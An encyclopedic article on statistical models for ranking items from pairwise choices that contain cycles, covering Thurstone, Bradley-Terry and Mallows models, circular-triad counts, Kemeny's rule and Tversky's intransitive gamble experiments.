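# Bayesian aggregation of intransitive pairwise preferences

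## Rankings, pairwise choices and the ways they can contradict each other

Bayesian aggregation of intransitive pairwise preferences is a family of statistical methods for working out how people rank a set of things only from choices between two at a time, when some of those choices contradict each other. Statisticians call the things items, which may be sounds, job applicants or meeting places, and call the people who compare them assessors. Many assessors prefer A to B and B to C, but choose C over A. Their answers are intransitive, meaning that they contain a cycle, so no list from best to worst can reproduce them. Most of the methods treat such answers as imperfect evidence about an underlying ranking, and return probabilities over many possible rankings instead of the single list that older techniques return.

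### Why researchers ask about pairs

A ranking of n items gives each item a different rank from 1 (best) to n. There are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings: 6 for three items, 24 for four and 479,001,600 for twelve. An assessor who ranks the items directly has to weigh them all together. *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Non-Transitive Pair Comparison Data* (Crispino, Arjas and colleagues, 2017) points out that people are unlikely to manage this when there are many items or the items differ only slightly. For example, nobody can listen to twelve sounds at once. Saari (2021) gives cost and convenience as further reasons why paired comparisons are so common.

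Twelve items make n(n − 1)/2 = 66 pairs, and each assessor can answer some of them and skip the rest. The answers need not be consistent with any ranking. Three items make three pairs, and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. Six of these sets correspond to the six rankings, and the other two are cycles, one running in each direction. With twelve items there are 2⁶⁶ possible sets of answers, about 7 × 10¹⁹, of which fewer than half a billion agree with a ranking. The statistician Maurice Kendall, writing in *Biometrics*, saw some merit in allowing cycles, because paired comparisons can then reveal whatever produces them, while a ranking cannot contain them at all.

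### One assessor, three answers

The smallest intransitive data set has one assessor, who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Every ranking of the three items contradicts at least one of these choices.

| Ranking, best to worst | Answers that conflict with it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A |
| B, C, A | A over B |
| C, A, B | B over C |
| A, C, B | B over C; C over A |
| B, A, C | A over B; C over A |
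| C, B, A | A over B; B over C |

Three of the six possible rankings conflict with one answer each, and the other three conflict with two. The three best-fitting rankings put each item first once, second once and last once, so the answers give no information about which item this assessor likes most, but they do count against the other three rankings.

Crispino and colleagues analysed a listening experiment in which 37 of 46 people contradicted themselves. They list lapses of concentration, typing errors and confusion as causes of such contradictions. They add that an assessor often works out a ranking only while comparing the pairs, and that remembering how earlier items compared becomes harder as the series gets longer.

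Near-ties make contradictions more likely. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) builds on well-documented evidence from psychology that people make more errors and take longer to answer when two options are close in value. An assessor who finds B and C almost equally good may pick either, and one mistaken choice can complete a cycle.

Preferences can also change between questions. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, observed that people who face the same pair repeatedly sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other, even without learning or a lasting change of taste. If an assessor changes their mind between the second and third questions, their answers can form a cycle even though their ranking was consistent at every moment.

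The remaining cause involves no slip and no change. Suppose an employer compares applicants on intelligence and experience, cares more about intelligence, but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore adopts a rule: if two applicants differ by more than some threshold ε on intelligence, take the brighter one; otherwise take the more experienced one. In Tversky's example, relabelled here, the applicants have these scores:

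| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2ε | 6ε |
| B | 3ε | 4ε |
| C | 4ε | 2ε |

A and B differ by exactly ε on intelligence, which does not exceed the threshold, so the employer chooses by experience and prefers A. The employer prefers B to C for the same reason. C and A differ by 2ε, so the employer chooses by intelligence and prefers C. These are the three answers in the small data set, and the employer would give them again if asked. The answers alone do not distinguish this employer from an assessor who ranks A first, B second and C third but made a mistake on the last question.

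The difference matters in economics because a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options, can exist only if preferences are transitive. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) used experimental evidence to argue that utility theory does not describe individuals' preferences, even approximately, in many economic situations.

### Cycles in answers, in probabilities and in votes

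Writers use the word "intransitive" for three kinds of cycle: one in the answers a person gives when asked about each pair once, one in the probabilities of a person's choices over many repetitions, and one in a group's majority votes. Any of them can occur without the others.

Cyclic answers can be common even when an assessor's ranking is fixed. Suppose an assessor ranks A above B and B above C, but answers each question wrongly one time in five, independently of the other questions. Over many repetitions, the assessor chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 80% of the time each, so the majority choices don't form a cycle. In a single pass through the three pairs, however, the answers form a cycle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or about one pass in six.

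*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an example of the opposite case. A doctoral student regularly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre (A) over the library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times, so her choice frequencies form a cycle. She explains that she teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always picks the nearer place. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Each choice follows that day's ranking, and the cycle appears only when the student adds up the choices across days.

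A second adviser in the same example chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These frequencies contain no cycle, but an adviser who always picks the nearer place could not produce them. For such an adviser, A would be nearer than B on 90% of occasions and B nearer than C on 90%, so both would hold on at least 80% of occasions. A would be nearer than C on all of those, so the true rate of choosing A over C would have to be at least 80%. Momentary rankings can therefore fail to explain choice frequencies that have no cycle, even though they can fully explain some that do.

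Replacing the first adviser's three teaching days with three voters gives the best-known cycle, the "paradox of voting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

| Voter | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

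Even when each voter ranks A, B and C consistently, two-thirds of them can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. There are 216 ways to assign one of the six possible rankings to each of three voters, and only 12 of them, about 5.6%, contain the kind of disagreement that produces a cycle.

Pooling a group's answers too early can hide whether a cycle comes from individuals contradicting themselves, consistent individuals disagreeing with each other, or both. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that the majority choices in a sample can match an intransitive pattern perfectly even if no participant chose according to that pattern. Crispino and colleagues therefore keep each assessor's answers separate and use the term "non-transitive" only for cycles within one person's answers.

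### Degrees of transitivity in choice probabilities

Because real choices vary from one occasion to the next, theorists have restated transitivity as a condition on probabilities. Write p(i, j) for the probability that a person chooses item i over item j, so that p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three versions. Each applies to every three items i, j and k for which p(i, j) ≥ 1/2 and p(j, k) ≥ 1/2:

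- weak stochastic transitivity: p(i, k) ≥ 1/2
- moderate stochastic transitivity: p(i, k) ≥ min{p(i, j), p(j, k)}
- strong stochastic transitivity: p(i, k) ≥ max{p(i, j), p(j, k)}

If someone chooses A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.8, the weak condition requires that they choose A over C with probability at least 0.5, the moderate condition at least 0.7 and the strong condition at least 0.8. The strong condition implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. The assessor who errs one time in five satisfies all three, since every probability equals 0.8. The adviser with three teaching days fails even the weak condition, because she chooses A over C only a third of the time.

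Weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when the more frequent choices fit a single order, possibly with ties. Strong stochastic transitivity follows from the more specific assumption that every item has a score on a single scale and that the chance of choosing one item over another rises with the difference between their scores. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains this link by distance, noting that when three items lie on one scale, the gap between the outer two must be at least as large as either gap inside it.

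Checking any of these conditions requires repeated choices. Researchers usually adopt weak stochastic transitivity as the null hypothesis and look for violations, but Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, objects that failing to find violations is no evidence that the condition holds, because there may be too little data to detect them. Toyoda's test makes violation the null hypothesis, so rejecting it is evidence for transitivity. The paper's simulations use between 100 and 900 comparisons of every pair. To learn about an assessor who judges each pair at most once, a statistician must make up for the missing repetitions with assumptions and other people's answers.

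### From answers to probabilities

Bayesian statistics offers a way to do this openly. It starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the unknowns before the data come in. For one assessor and three items, a natural prior gives each of the six rankings a probability of 1/6.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers if a particular ranking is the true one. It depends on a model of how rankings produce answers. If assessors always answered in line with their rankings, a cycle in the small data set would have zero likelihood under all six rankings, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The likelihood must therefore allow for answers that depart from the ranking before a cycle can provide any information about it.

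Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the unknowns given the data.

posterior probability of a ranking = (prior × likelihood for that ranking) ÷ (sum of prior × likelihood over all rankings)

This calculation takes a minute with six possible rankings. With twelve items and 46 assessors, however, the unknowns include a ranking for each person, each with almost half a billion possible values, and nobody can compute the sum directly. Statisticians instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from a posterior distribution that they cannot compute. In a common version, the computer starts from a guess, proposes a small change such as swapping two items, and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the new guess's posterior probability to the old one's. The sum cancels out of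 this ratio, so the computer never needs to calculate it. After enough steps, the chain visits each possibility roughly in proportion to its posterior probability, and the share of visits in which A ranks first estimates the probability that A is first. A chain that has not run long enough gives misleading answers, so users inspect its path before trusting the results.

The methods estimate two kinds of ranking. The consensus ranking, ρ, is a shared ranking around which the assessors' own rankings scatter. The individual ranking of assessor j, R_j, covers all n items, including those in pairs that the assessor never saw. Each ranking has its own posterior distribution, so an analyst can report a 90% probability that A is the group's favourite and also report that the candidates for second place are almost equally probable. Crispino and colleagues suggest using the individual rankings for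 personal recommendations and for studying how preferences vary with people's backgrounds. The approach assumes that every assessor has such a ranking, which is not true of the employer with two criteria.

Estimating both quantities together also helps when an assessor's answers don't determine a ranking on their own. The three answers in the assessor's cycle fit the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B equally well. If the other assessors mostly rank A above B and B above C, then A, B, C becomes the most probable ranking for this assessor too, and the other rankings share the remaining probability.

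## 1927 to 1957: scores, circular triads and the first Mallows model

The likelihood of a cycle depends on how an assessor arrives at each answer. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people compare fluctuating impressions of the items, which makes contradictions unavoidable when two items are close. In 1957 the statistician Colin Mallows derived a distribution over whole rankings from pairwise answers, but only by discarding every set of answers that contained a cycle.

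### Thurstone's noisy impressions

Thurstone assumed that an item has a fixed value, but that an assessor perceives this value slightly differently each time. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, write the perceived value of item i as s_i + ε_i, where s_i is the fixed value and ε_i is a random error. The assessor chooses whichever item seems better at that moment. Item i therefore beats item k when

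s_i + ε_i > s_k + ε_k, or equivalently ε_k − ε_i < s_i − s_k.

Thurstone took the errors to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest case they are independent and all have the same variance, σ². The difference between two such errors is also normal, with mean zero and variance 2σ², so

p(i, k) = Φ((s_i − s_k) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When two items have the same value, the assessor picks each half the time. When their values differ by σ√2, the assessor picks the better one 84% of the time, and when they differ by twice as much, 98% of the time.

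The general version has far more parameters, because each item has its own mean and variance and each pair of items has its own correlation (Marden, 2017, *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*). Thurstone suggested simplifying it by setting the variances equal and the correlations to zero.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the main alternative in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula in the late 1920s to rate players in a chess tournament, but Bradley and Terry found it independently. Zermelo used game results, so his version involved no assessors.

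One way to derive the formula starts from odds, meaning the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the opposite choice. Suppose that odds multiply along a chain. Someone who chooses A over B with odds of 2 to 1, and B over C with odds of 3 to 1, must then choose A over C with odds of 6 to 1. I. J. Good proposed this requirement in 1955, and it determines the whole model. Pick any item as a reference and let μ_i be the odds of choosing item i over it. The odds of choosing the reference item over item k are then 1/μ_k, so the odds of choosing i over k are μ_i/μ_k. Turning these odds back into a probability gives

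p(i, k) = μ_i / (μ_i + μ_k).

The logarithm of μ_i is the item's score, and the log-odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference between their scores. Multiplying every μ by the same constant does not change the probabilities, so only the ratios between the μ values are meaningful.

The Bradley-Terry model also fits Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions, but with a different distribution of errors. Hamilton and colleagues relate a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, in which each impression results from many small stimuli. If the impression is the average of the stimuli, the errors are normal and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the strongest of them, the errors have a different distribution, which leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

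The choice between the Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's equal-variance model rarely matters much. For example, if an assessor chooses A over B with probability 0.7 and B over C with probability 0.8, the probability of choosing A over C is 0.903 under Bradley-Terry and 0.914 under Thurstone's model.

### Consistent scores can produce inconsistent answers

Both figures exceed 0.8, as strong stochastic transitivity requires. The two models satisfy that condition for any scores, because the probability of choosing the higher-scoring item depends only on the gap between the two scores and rises with it.

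Thurstone's model loses this property when the variances differ. An item whose perceived quality varies widely can beat a weak rival less often than a steadier item with a slightly lower average. Weak stochastic transitivity still holds if the errors are independent, because in any pair the item with the higher average wins more than half the time.

None of this prevents cycles in the answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that three answers form a cycle depends on how far apart the scores are:

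| Odds of A over B, and of B over C | p(A, B) and p(B, C) | p(A, C) | Chance that three answers form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 17.8% |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 94% | 7.5% |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 99% | 2.0% |

Crispino and colleagues also observe that data from a Bradley-Terry model are often intransitive, particularly when some scores are close together. A cycle in someone's answers is therefore no evidence against either model.

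Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely whatever the scores, so the direction of a cycle is no evidence about the ranking. For example, if the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45, and the reverse cycle has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45. Direction is evidence about the ranking if the error rate is constant. An assessor who ranks the items A, B, C and gets each answer wrong one time in five produces the first cycle 12.8% of the time, because it takes one mistake, and the reverse cycle only 3.2% of the time, because it takes two.

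### Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to a cycle

Take the assessor from the smallest intransitive data set, who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The Bradley-Terry model treats the answers as independent once the scores are known, so the likelihood is the product of three probabilities:

L = μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B) × μ_B/(μ_B + μ_C) × μ_C/(μ_C + μ_A)
 = μ_A μ_B μ_C / [(μ_A + μ_B)(μ_B + μ_C)(μ_C + μ_A)].

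For any two positive numbers, x + y is at least 2√(xy), with equality only when x = y. Applying this to each bracket shows that the denominator is at least 8 μ_A μ_B μ_C. The likelihood is therefore at most 1/8, which it reaches only when all three scores are equal. In the best-fitting model, the assessor is equally likely to prefer either item in every pair.

More data of the same kind do not change this result. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2023) considers three rock-paper-scissors players, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. If each pair plays equally often, then after any number of rounds the Bradley-Terry model correctly rates the players as equal, but it estimates every probability of winning at 1/2, when the true probabilities are all 0 or 1.

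The results are worse if some pairs meet more often than others. Suppose rock plays scissors 20 times, and the other two pairs play 10 times each. The fitted values of μ are about 1.52 for rock, 1 for paper and 0.66 for scissors. Rock ranks first only because it played more games against the opponent it beats. The model also gives paper a 40% chance of beating rock, although paper won all ten of their games. Experimenters who show each assessor a different selection of pairs run a similar risk if the selection is uneven. Spearing and colleagues respond by adding terms for cycles to the model.

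This behaviour follows from the likelihood. Each win for item i multiplies the numerator by μ_i, while the denominator depends only on which pairs the assessors compared. For a given list of comparisons, the estimates therefore depend only on each item's number of wins. The best-fitting scores make each item's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. A three-item cycle gives each item one win in either direction, so reversing all three answers doesn't change the estimates.

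The fit also doesn't depend on who gave which answer. The basic models have one set of scores for everyone, and Crispino and colleagues note that fitting the Bradley-Terry model in effect merges the data from all assessors. Suppose there are two groups of three people. In the first, the members have the same consistent rankings as the three voters in Condorcet's paradox. In the second, two people give the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" and one gives the reverse cycle. Both groups prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, so the model fits them identically, although only the first group's members are consistent. Later models address this by giving each assessor separate scores.

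### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith instead measured how inconsistent a single assessor is. Their measure counts circular triads, meaning cycles among three items, and requires an answer for every pair.

Counting the triads one by one would be slow, but there is a shortcut. Any three items either form a cycle, in which each item wins once, or contain exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with a_i wins in total beats both of the others in as many triads as there are ways to choose two of the items it defeated. That number is C(a_i, 2) = a_i(a_i − 1)/2. There are C(n, 3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads altogether, so the number of circular ones is

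T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(a_i, 2),

where the sum runs over all the items. The formula needs only the number of wins for each item.

Hamilton and colleagues give the example of a five-team tournament in which the results follow the order A, B, C, D, E, except that E beat A.

| Team | Defeated | Wins, a_i | C(a_i, 2) | Bradley-Terry μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 | 7.57 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 | 7.57 |
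| C | D, E | 2 | 1 | 2.75 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

There are C(5, 3) = 10 triads, and the fourth column adds up to 7, so three are circular: A, B, E; A, C, E; and A, D, E. The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B equal ratings, and does the same for D and E, because it depends only on wins.

To compare assessors who judged different numbers of items, Kendall and Babington Smith divided T by the largest number of circular triads possible. This maximum is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Their coefficient of consistence is

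ζ = 1 − T/T_max.

The coefficient ζ equals 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. Five items allow at most five circular triads, so the tournament, which has three, has ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The assessor with three items and one circular triad has ζ = 0, because three items allow at most one.

Random answers make a quarter of all triads circular on average, which is 2.5 of the 10 triads for five items and 55 of the 220 for twelve. A statistical test can show whether an assessor did better than this. Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, lists the largest counts that pass at the 5% level: 3 circular triads out of 35 for seven items, 7 out of 56 for eight, and 13 out of 84 for nine. With five items, even a perfectly consistent set of answers cannot pass at that level, because 120 of the 1,024 possible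 sets agree with a ranking and one of them would appear by chance 12% of the time. Software for larger tests uses a chi-square approximation, which may be incorrect for fewer than eight items, according to R Documentation's *circular*.

Iida repeats three explanations that Kendall and Babington Smith offered for a low coefficient: the items may differ too little for the assessor to tell them apart, the property may not lie on a single scale, or several effects may operate at once. The coefficient alone does not distinguish between these causes. In taste tests and similar work, researchers assume that the items have an order and use the count of circular triads to judge whether the assessor is competent. For the analytic hierarchy process, a method for structuring complex decisions, Iida instead assumes that the decision-maker is competent and uses the count to judge whether the items have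 an order.

### One reversed answer, one cycle or a hundred

Regenwetter and colleagues object that the number of cycles is a poor measure of how far someone is from being consistent. They imagine 102 octagons and 102 triangles, each set numbered from 0 to 101. A person prefers octagons with larger numbers, except that they prefer octagon 0 to octagon 2, which creates one cycle, through octagon 1. They also prefer triangles with larger numbers, except that they prefer triangle 0 to triangle 101, which creates 100 cycles, one through each triangle in between. In both cases, reversing a single answer would restore a perfect ranking.

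One reversed answer in an otherwise consistent set creates as many circular triads as there are items ranked between the two being compared. The five-team tournament has three because B, C and D lie between A and E. If C had beaten A and E had not, there would have been only one, and the coefficient of consistence would have been 0.8 instead of 0.4. If the only reversal had been B beating A, there would have been none, because the results would have matched the ranking B, A, C, D, E. Three is more than random results would produce on average, even though nine of the tournament's ten results fit one ranking.

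It is still defensible for the count to penalise preferring the worst item to the best more heavily than confusing two neighbours, because the first is a stranger answer. But people most often make mistakes between items they find almost equally good, and those mistakes may create no cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a count of zero indicates transitivity, but point out that a group with few cycles can significantly violate a statistical model of transitive preference when a group with many more cycles does not.

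Another measure is the smallest number of answers that a ranking can conflict with. It treats the octagons and triangles alike, since it is one in both cases, and it is also one for the five-team tournament and for the assessor with three items. By finding this minimum, the analyst learns which ranking fits best as well as how badly it fits. The same count of conflicts appears in the Mallows model.

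### From pairwise answers to the Mallows model

Mallows published his model in 1957. He built on an idea attributed to Babington Smith, in which a judge arrives at a ranking by comparing every pair and starts again whenever the results are inconsistent. Babington Smith's version has a separate probability for every pair, which makes 66 parameters for twelve items. Mallows considered several simpler versions, and the best known of them has just one probability for all pairs. Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, set out the procedure:

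1. Start from a true order of the items, ρ.
2. For every pair, independently, give the answer that agrees with ρ with probability p, where p is more than 1/2, and the opposite answer otherwise.
3. If the answers contain a cycle, discard all of them and return to step 2.
4. If they contain no cycle, they correspond to exactly one ranking. Report it.

The probability of each ranking follows in a few lines. Let d be the number of pairs that a ranking r puts in the opposite order from ρ, which is the Kendall distance between them. To produce r, the judge must give d wrong answers and C(n, 2) − d right ones, where C(n, 2) is the number of pairs. This happens with probability

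p^(C(n, 2) − d) × (1 − p)^d = p^C(n, 2) × ((1 − p)/p)^d.

The factor p^C(n, 2) is the same for every ranking, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Writing φ for (1 − p)/p, which lies between 0 and 1, gives the Mallows model:

P(r) = φ^d / Z, where Z is the sum of φ^d over all rankings.

Each extra disagreement with the true order multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. If the judge is right 80% of the time, φ = 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. For three items whose true order is A, B, C, the calculation looks like this:

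| Outcome | Wrong answers | Probability before discarding | Probability after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.512 | 0.610 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Cycle with A over B | 1 | 0.128 | – |
| Cycle with B over A | 2 | 0.032 | – |

The same model usually appears in Bayesian papers as an exponential, with P(r) proportional to exp(−(α/n) × d). The two forms agree when the precision α equals n × ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 4.16 in this example. A judge who guesses has p = 1/2 and α = 0, so every ranking is equally probable. As p approaches 1, α grows without limit and the probability of the true order approaches 1.

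### What the derivation discards

The two cycles in the table occur 16% of the time, and the procedure discards them. One of them is as likely as the ranking B, A, C, which the procedure keeps, since both require a single mistake. The original Mallows model therefore describes people who have already removed every contradiction from their answers, and it assigns zero probability to a contradictory set.

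The amount discarded grows quickly with the number of items. A judge who is right 80% of the time gives answers without cycles in 84% of attempts with three items and 31% with five. With twelve items, the number in the listening experiment, this would happen about once in 115,000 attempts.

The procedure describes someone who compares the items privately and reports a ranking only when it is consistent, which is how Marden interprets it. It does not describe assessors who must answer each question as it comes, like those in the setting that Crispino and colleagues study, who cannot go back to check an earlier answer or start again. Later users of the model often kept the restriction to consistent answers. Lu and Boutilier, for example, allow people to skip any number of pairs but assume that each person's answers contain no cycle.

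Discarding cycles also changes the probabilities for individual pairs. In the three-item example, the judge initially puts A above C with probability 0.8, the same as for any other correctly ordered pair. Among the rankings that survive, A is above C with probability 0.914. The probability for neighbours in the true order, such as A and B, stays at 0.8. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) credits Mallows with showing that this probability depends only on how many places apart the two items are in the true order, and not on the total number of items. For items k places apart it is

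(k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k).

With φ = 1/4, this gives 0.800 for neighbours, 0.914 for items two places apart and 0.968 for items three places apart. Distant items end up in the right order more reliably than close ones, so the Mallows model resembles the score models more than its derivation suggests. The judge is equally likely to get any pair wrong, but reversing two distant items without creating a cycle requires further wrong answers about the items between them.

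Mallows also combined the procedure with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A ranking's probability is then proportional to a product in which each item's score, μ_i, appears once for every item ranked below it. This version needs a score for each item, whereas the one-probability version needs only an order and a single number for how closely people follow it.

### Computing the constant Z

The sum Z, called the partition function, has one term for every ranking, which makes it impractical to add up term by term when there are many items. With Kendall distance, however, it reduces to a short product:

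Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)).

To see why, note that you can build any ranking in exactly one way by adding the items one at a time, in the true order from best to worst. When you add the i-th item, i − 1 better items are already in place. Putting the new item last creates no disagreement with the true order, putting it one place higher creates one, and so on up to i − 1 disagreements if it goes first. The i-th item therefore contributes the factor 1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1). For three items and φ = 1/4, the product is 1 × 1.25 × 1.3125 = 1.64, and 1/1.64 gives the 0.610 in the table.

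In terms of the precision, φ = exp(−α/n), and the formula becomes

Z_n(α) = ∏ (1 − e^(−iα/n)) / (1 − e^(−α/n)), for i from 1 to n.

Kendall distance gives equal weight to a swap of the top two items and a swap of the bottom two, which does not suit every application. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (Alimohammadi and Asgari, 2025) reports that Persi Diaconis later extended the model to other distances, including the footrule. In all these versions, Z does not depend on which ranking is at the centre, because relabelling the items changes the centre but not the set of distances from it.

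### The most likely consensus and Kemeny's rule

Suppose that N assessors each give a complete ranking, and that the rankings come independently from a Mallows model with an unknown centre ρ. The likelihood is the product of N terms:

L(ρ) = φ^(total distance from ρ to the N rankings) / Z^N.

The denominator is the same for every ρ, and φ is less than 1, so the likelihood is highest when the total distance is smallest. The most likely consensus is therefore the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements across all assessors, whatever the value of φ.

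In 1785 Condorcet assumed that a correct order of policies exists and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. He proved that, for three options, the order with the fewest disagreements is the most likely to be correct. In 1959 John Kemeny proposed choosing the order with the fewest disagreements, whatever the number of options, and justified this rule by axioms, without a model of error. H. Peyton Young later extended Condorcet's argument to any number of options. Lu and Boutilier point out that Condorcet's voters and Mallows's judge follow the same model.

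Kemeny's rule and the Bradley-Terry model can disagree even when each assessor's preferences are consistent. Suppose three assessors rank three items ABC and two rank them BCA. Three of the five prefer A to B, three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C. The ranking ABC conflicts with four of the fifteen pairwise preferences, fewer than any other ranking, so Kemeny's rule places A first. But A wins six comparisons and B wins seven, so the Bradley-Terry model places B first and estimates the probability of choosing A over B at about 0.42. In that model, B's five wins over C are evidence that B has a high score, which also raises its estimated probability of beating A, whereas in a Mallows model with Kendall distance they are evidence only that B belongs above C.

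The most likely ranking can also be far from certain. If p is known to be 0.8 and all six rankings are equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability of A, B, C is 76%, that of B, A, C is 19% and that of B, C, A is 5%. Kemeny's rule returns only the first, so its output doesn't show that B has nearly a one-in-four chance of being the true favourite. The Kemeny ranking is also hard to find for long lists of items. Alimohammadi and Asgari avoid this problem by minimising the total footrule distance instead, which a standard matching algorithm can do quickly. They prove that, for rankings drawn from the models they study, the result converges to the true centre as the number of rankings grows.

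Condorcet and Mallows interpreted the model differently from some later users. For Condorcet, the true order is a fact about the world, and a voter who departs from it is mistaken. Lu and Boutilier use the same distribution for people whose tastes differ, so a ranking far from the centre is unusual but not wrong. Under this interpretation, the spread of rankings around the consensus measures disagreement between people, and the model does not account for mistakes people make about their own rankings.

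Kemeny's criterion works on answers that contain cycles. In the five-team tournament, the ranking A, B, C, D, E conflicts with one result and every other ranking conflicts with at least two, so the criterion ranks A above B and D above E, two pairs that the Bradley-Terry model leaves tied. The likelihood can also be computed from cyclic answers if the analyst uses them as they stand and omits Mallows's third step. A ranking that conflicts with c of an assessor's M answers gives those answers the probability p^(M − c) × (1 − p)^c. For the assessor who chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, this is 0.128 under each of the three rankings that conflict with one answer, and 0.032 under each of the three that conflict with two.

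## 1969 to 2024: are intransitive choices errors or real preferences?

A likelihood that counts conflicts with a ranking treats at least one answer in every cycle as wrong. In 1969 Tversky tried to produce cycles that were not mistakes by offering people choices where following a sensible-looking rule leads to intransitive preferences. Other researchers have since reanalysed his data on eight students, and their counts of intransitive students range from one to six.

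### Five gambles

Each of the gambles offered a single prize and a chance of winning it:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step from A to E takes 25 cents off the prize and adds 1/24, about four percentage points, to the chance of winning. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance as the black part of a disc, so a one-step difference was obvious in the prize and hard to see in the chance.

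Tversky expected some students to use a lexicographic semiorder, like the employer with two criteria. These students would choose the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differed by more than a threshold, and the one with the bigger prize otherwise. With a threshold of 2/24, a student takes the bigger prize when two gambles are one or two steps apart and the better chance when they are three or four steps apart. This student prefers A to B and B to D, but D to A. Five of the ten triads are circular, which is the maximum, and every gamble wins exactly two of its four comparisons. As with a single cycle, the Bradley-Terry model would therefore put every choice probability at 1/2, even though the student always chooses the same gamble from a given pair.

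In a first session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between A and E. Tversky invited back the eight who usually took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually took E over A. They came once a week for five weeks and chose four times per session from each of the ten pairs, which were mixed with other gambles. This gave 20 choices per student for each pair. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

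Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices. The first student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but A over E only 15%. Under weak stochastic transitivity, majority choices cannot form a cycle. To test this, Tversky replaced each proportion that violated it with 1/2 and measured how much less probable the data became. He reported significant violations for five students. All the violations ran in the direction he had predicted, whereas random choices should have produced cycles in both directions equally often.

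One of the five described the rule almost exactly when interviewed afterwards. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In a second experiment, students chose between fictional college applicants. One student who was shown his own cycles said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After hearing an explanation of the rule that could produce such cycles, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

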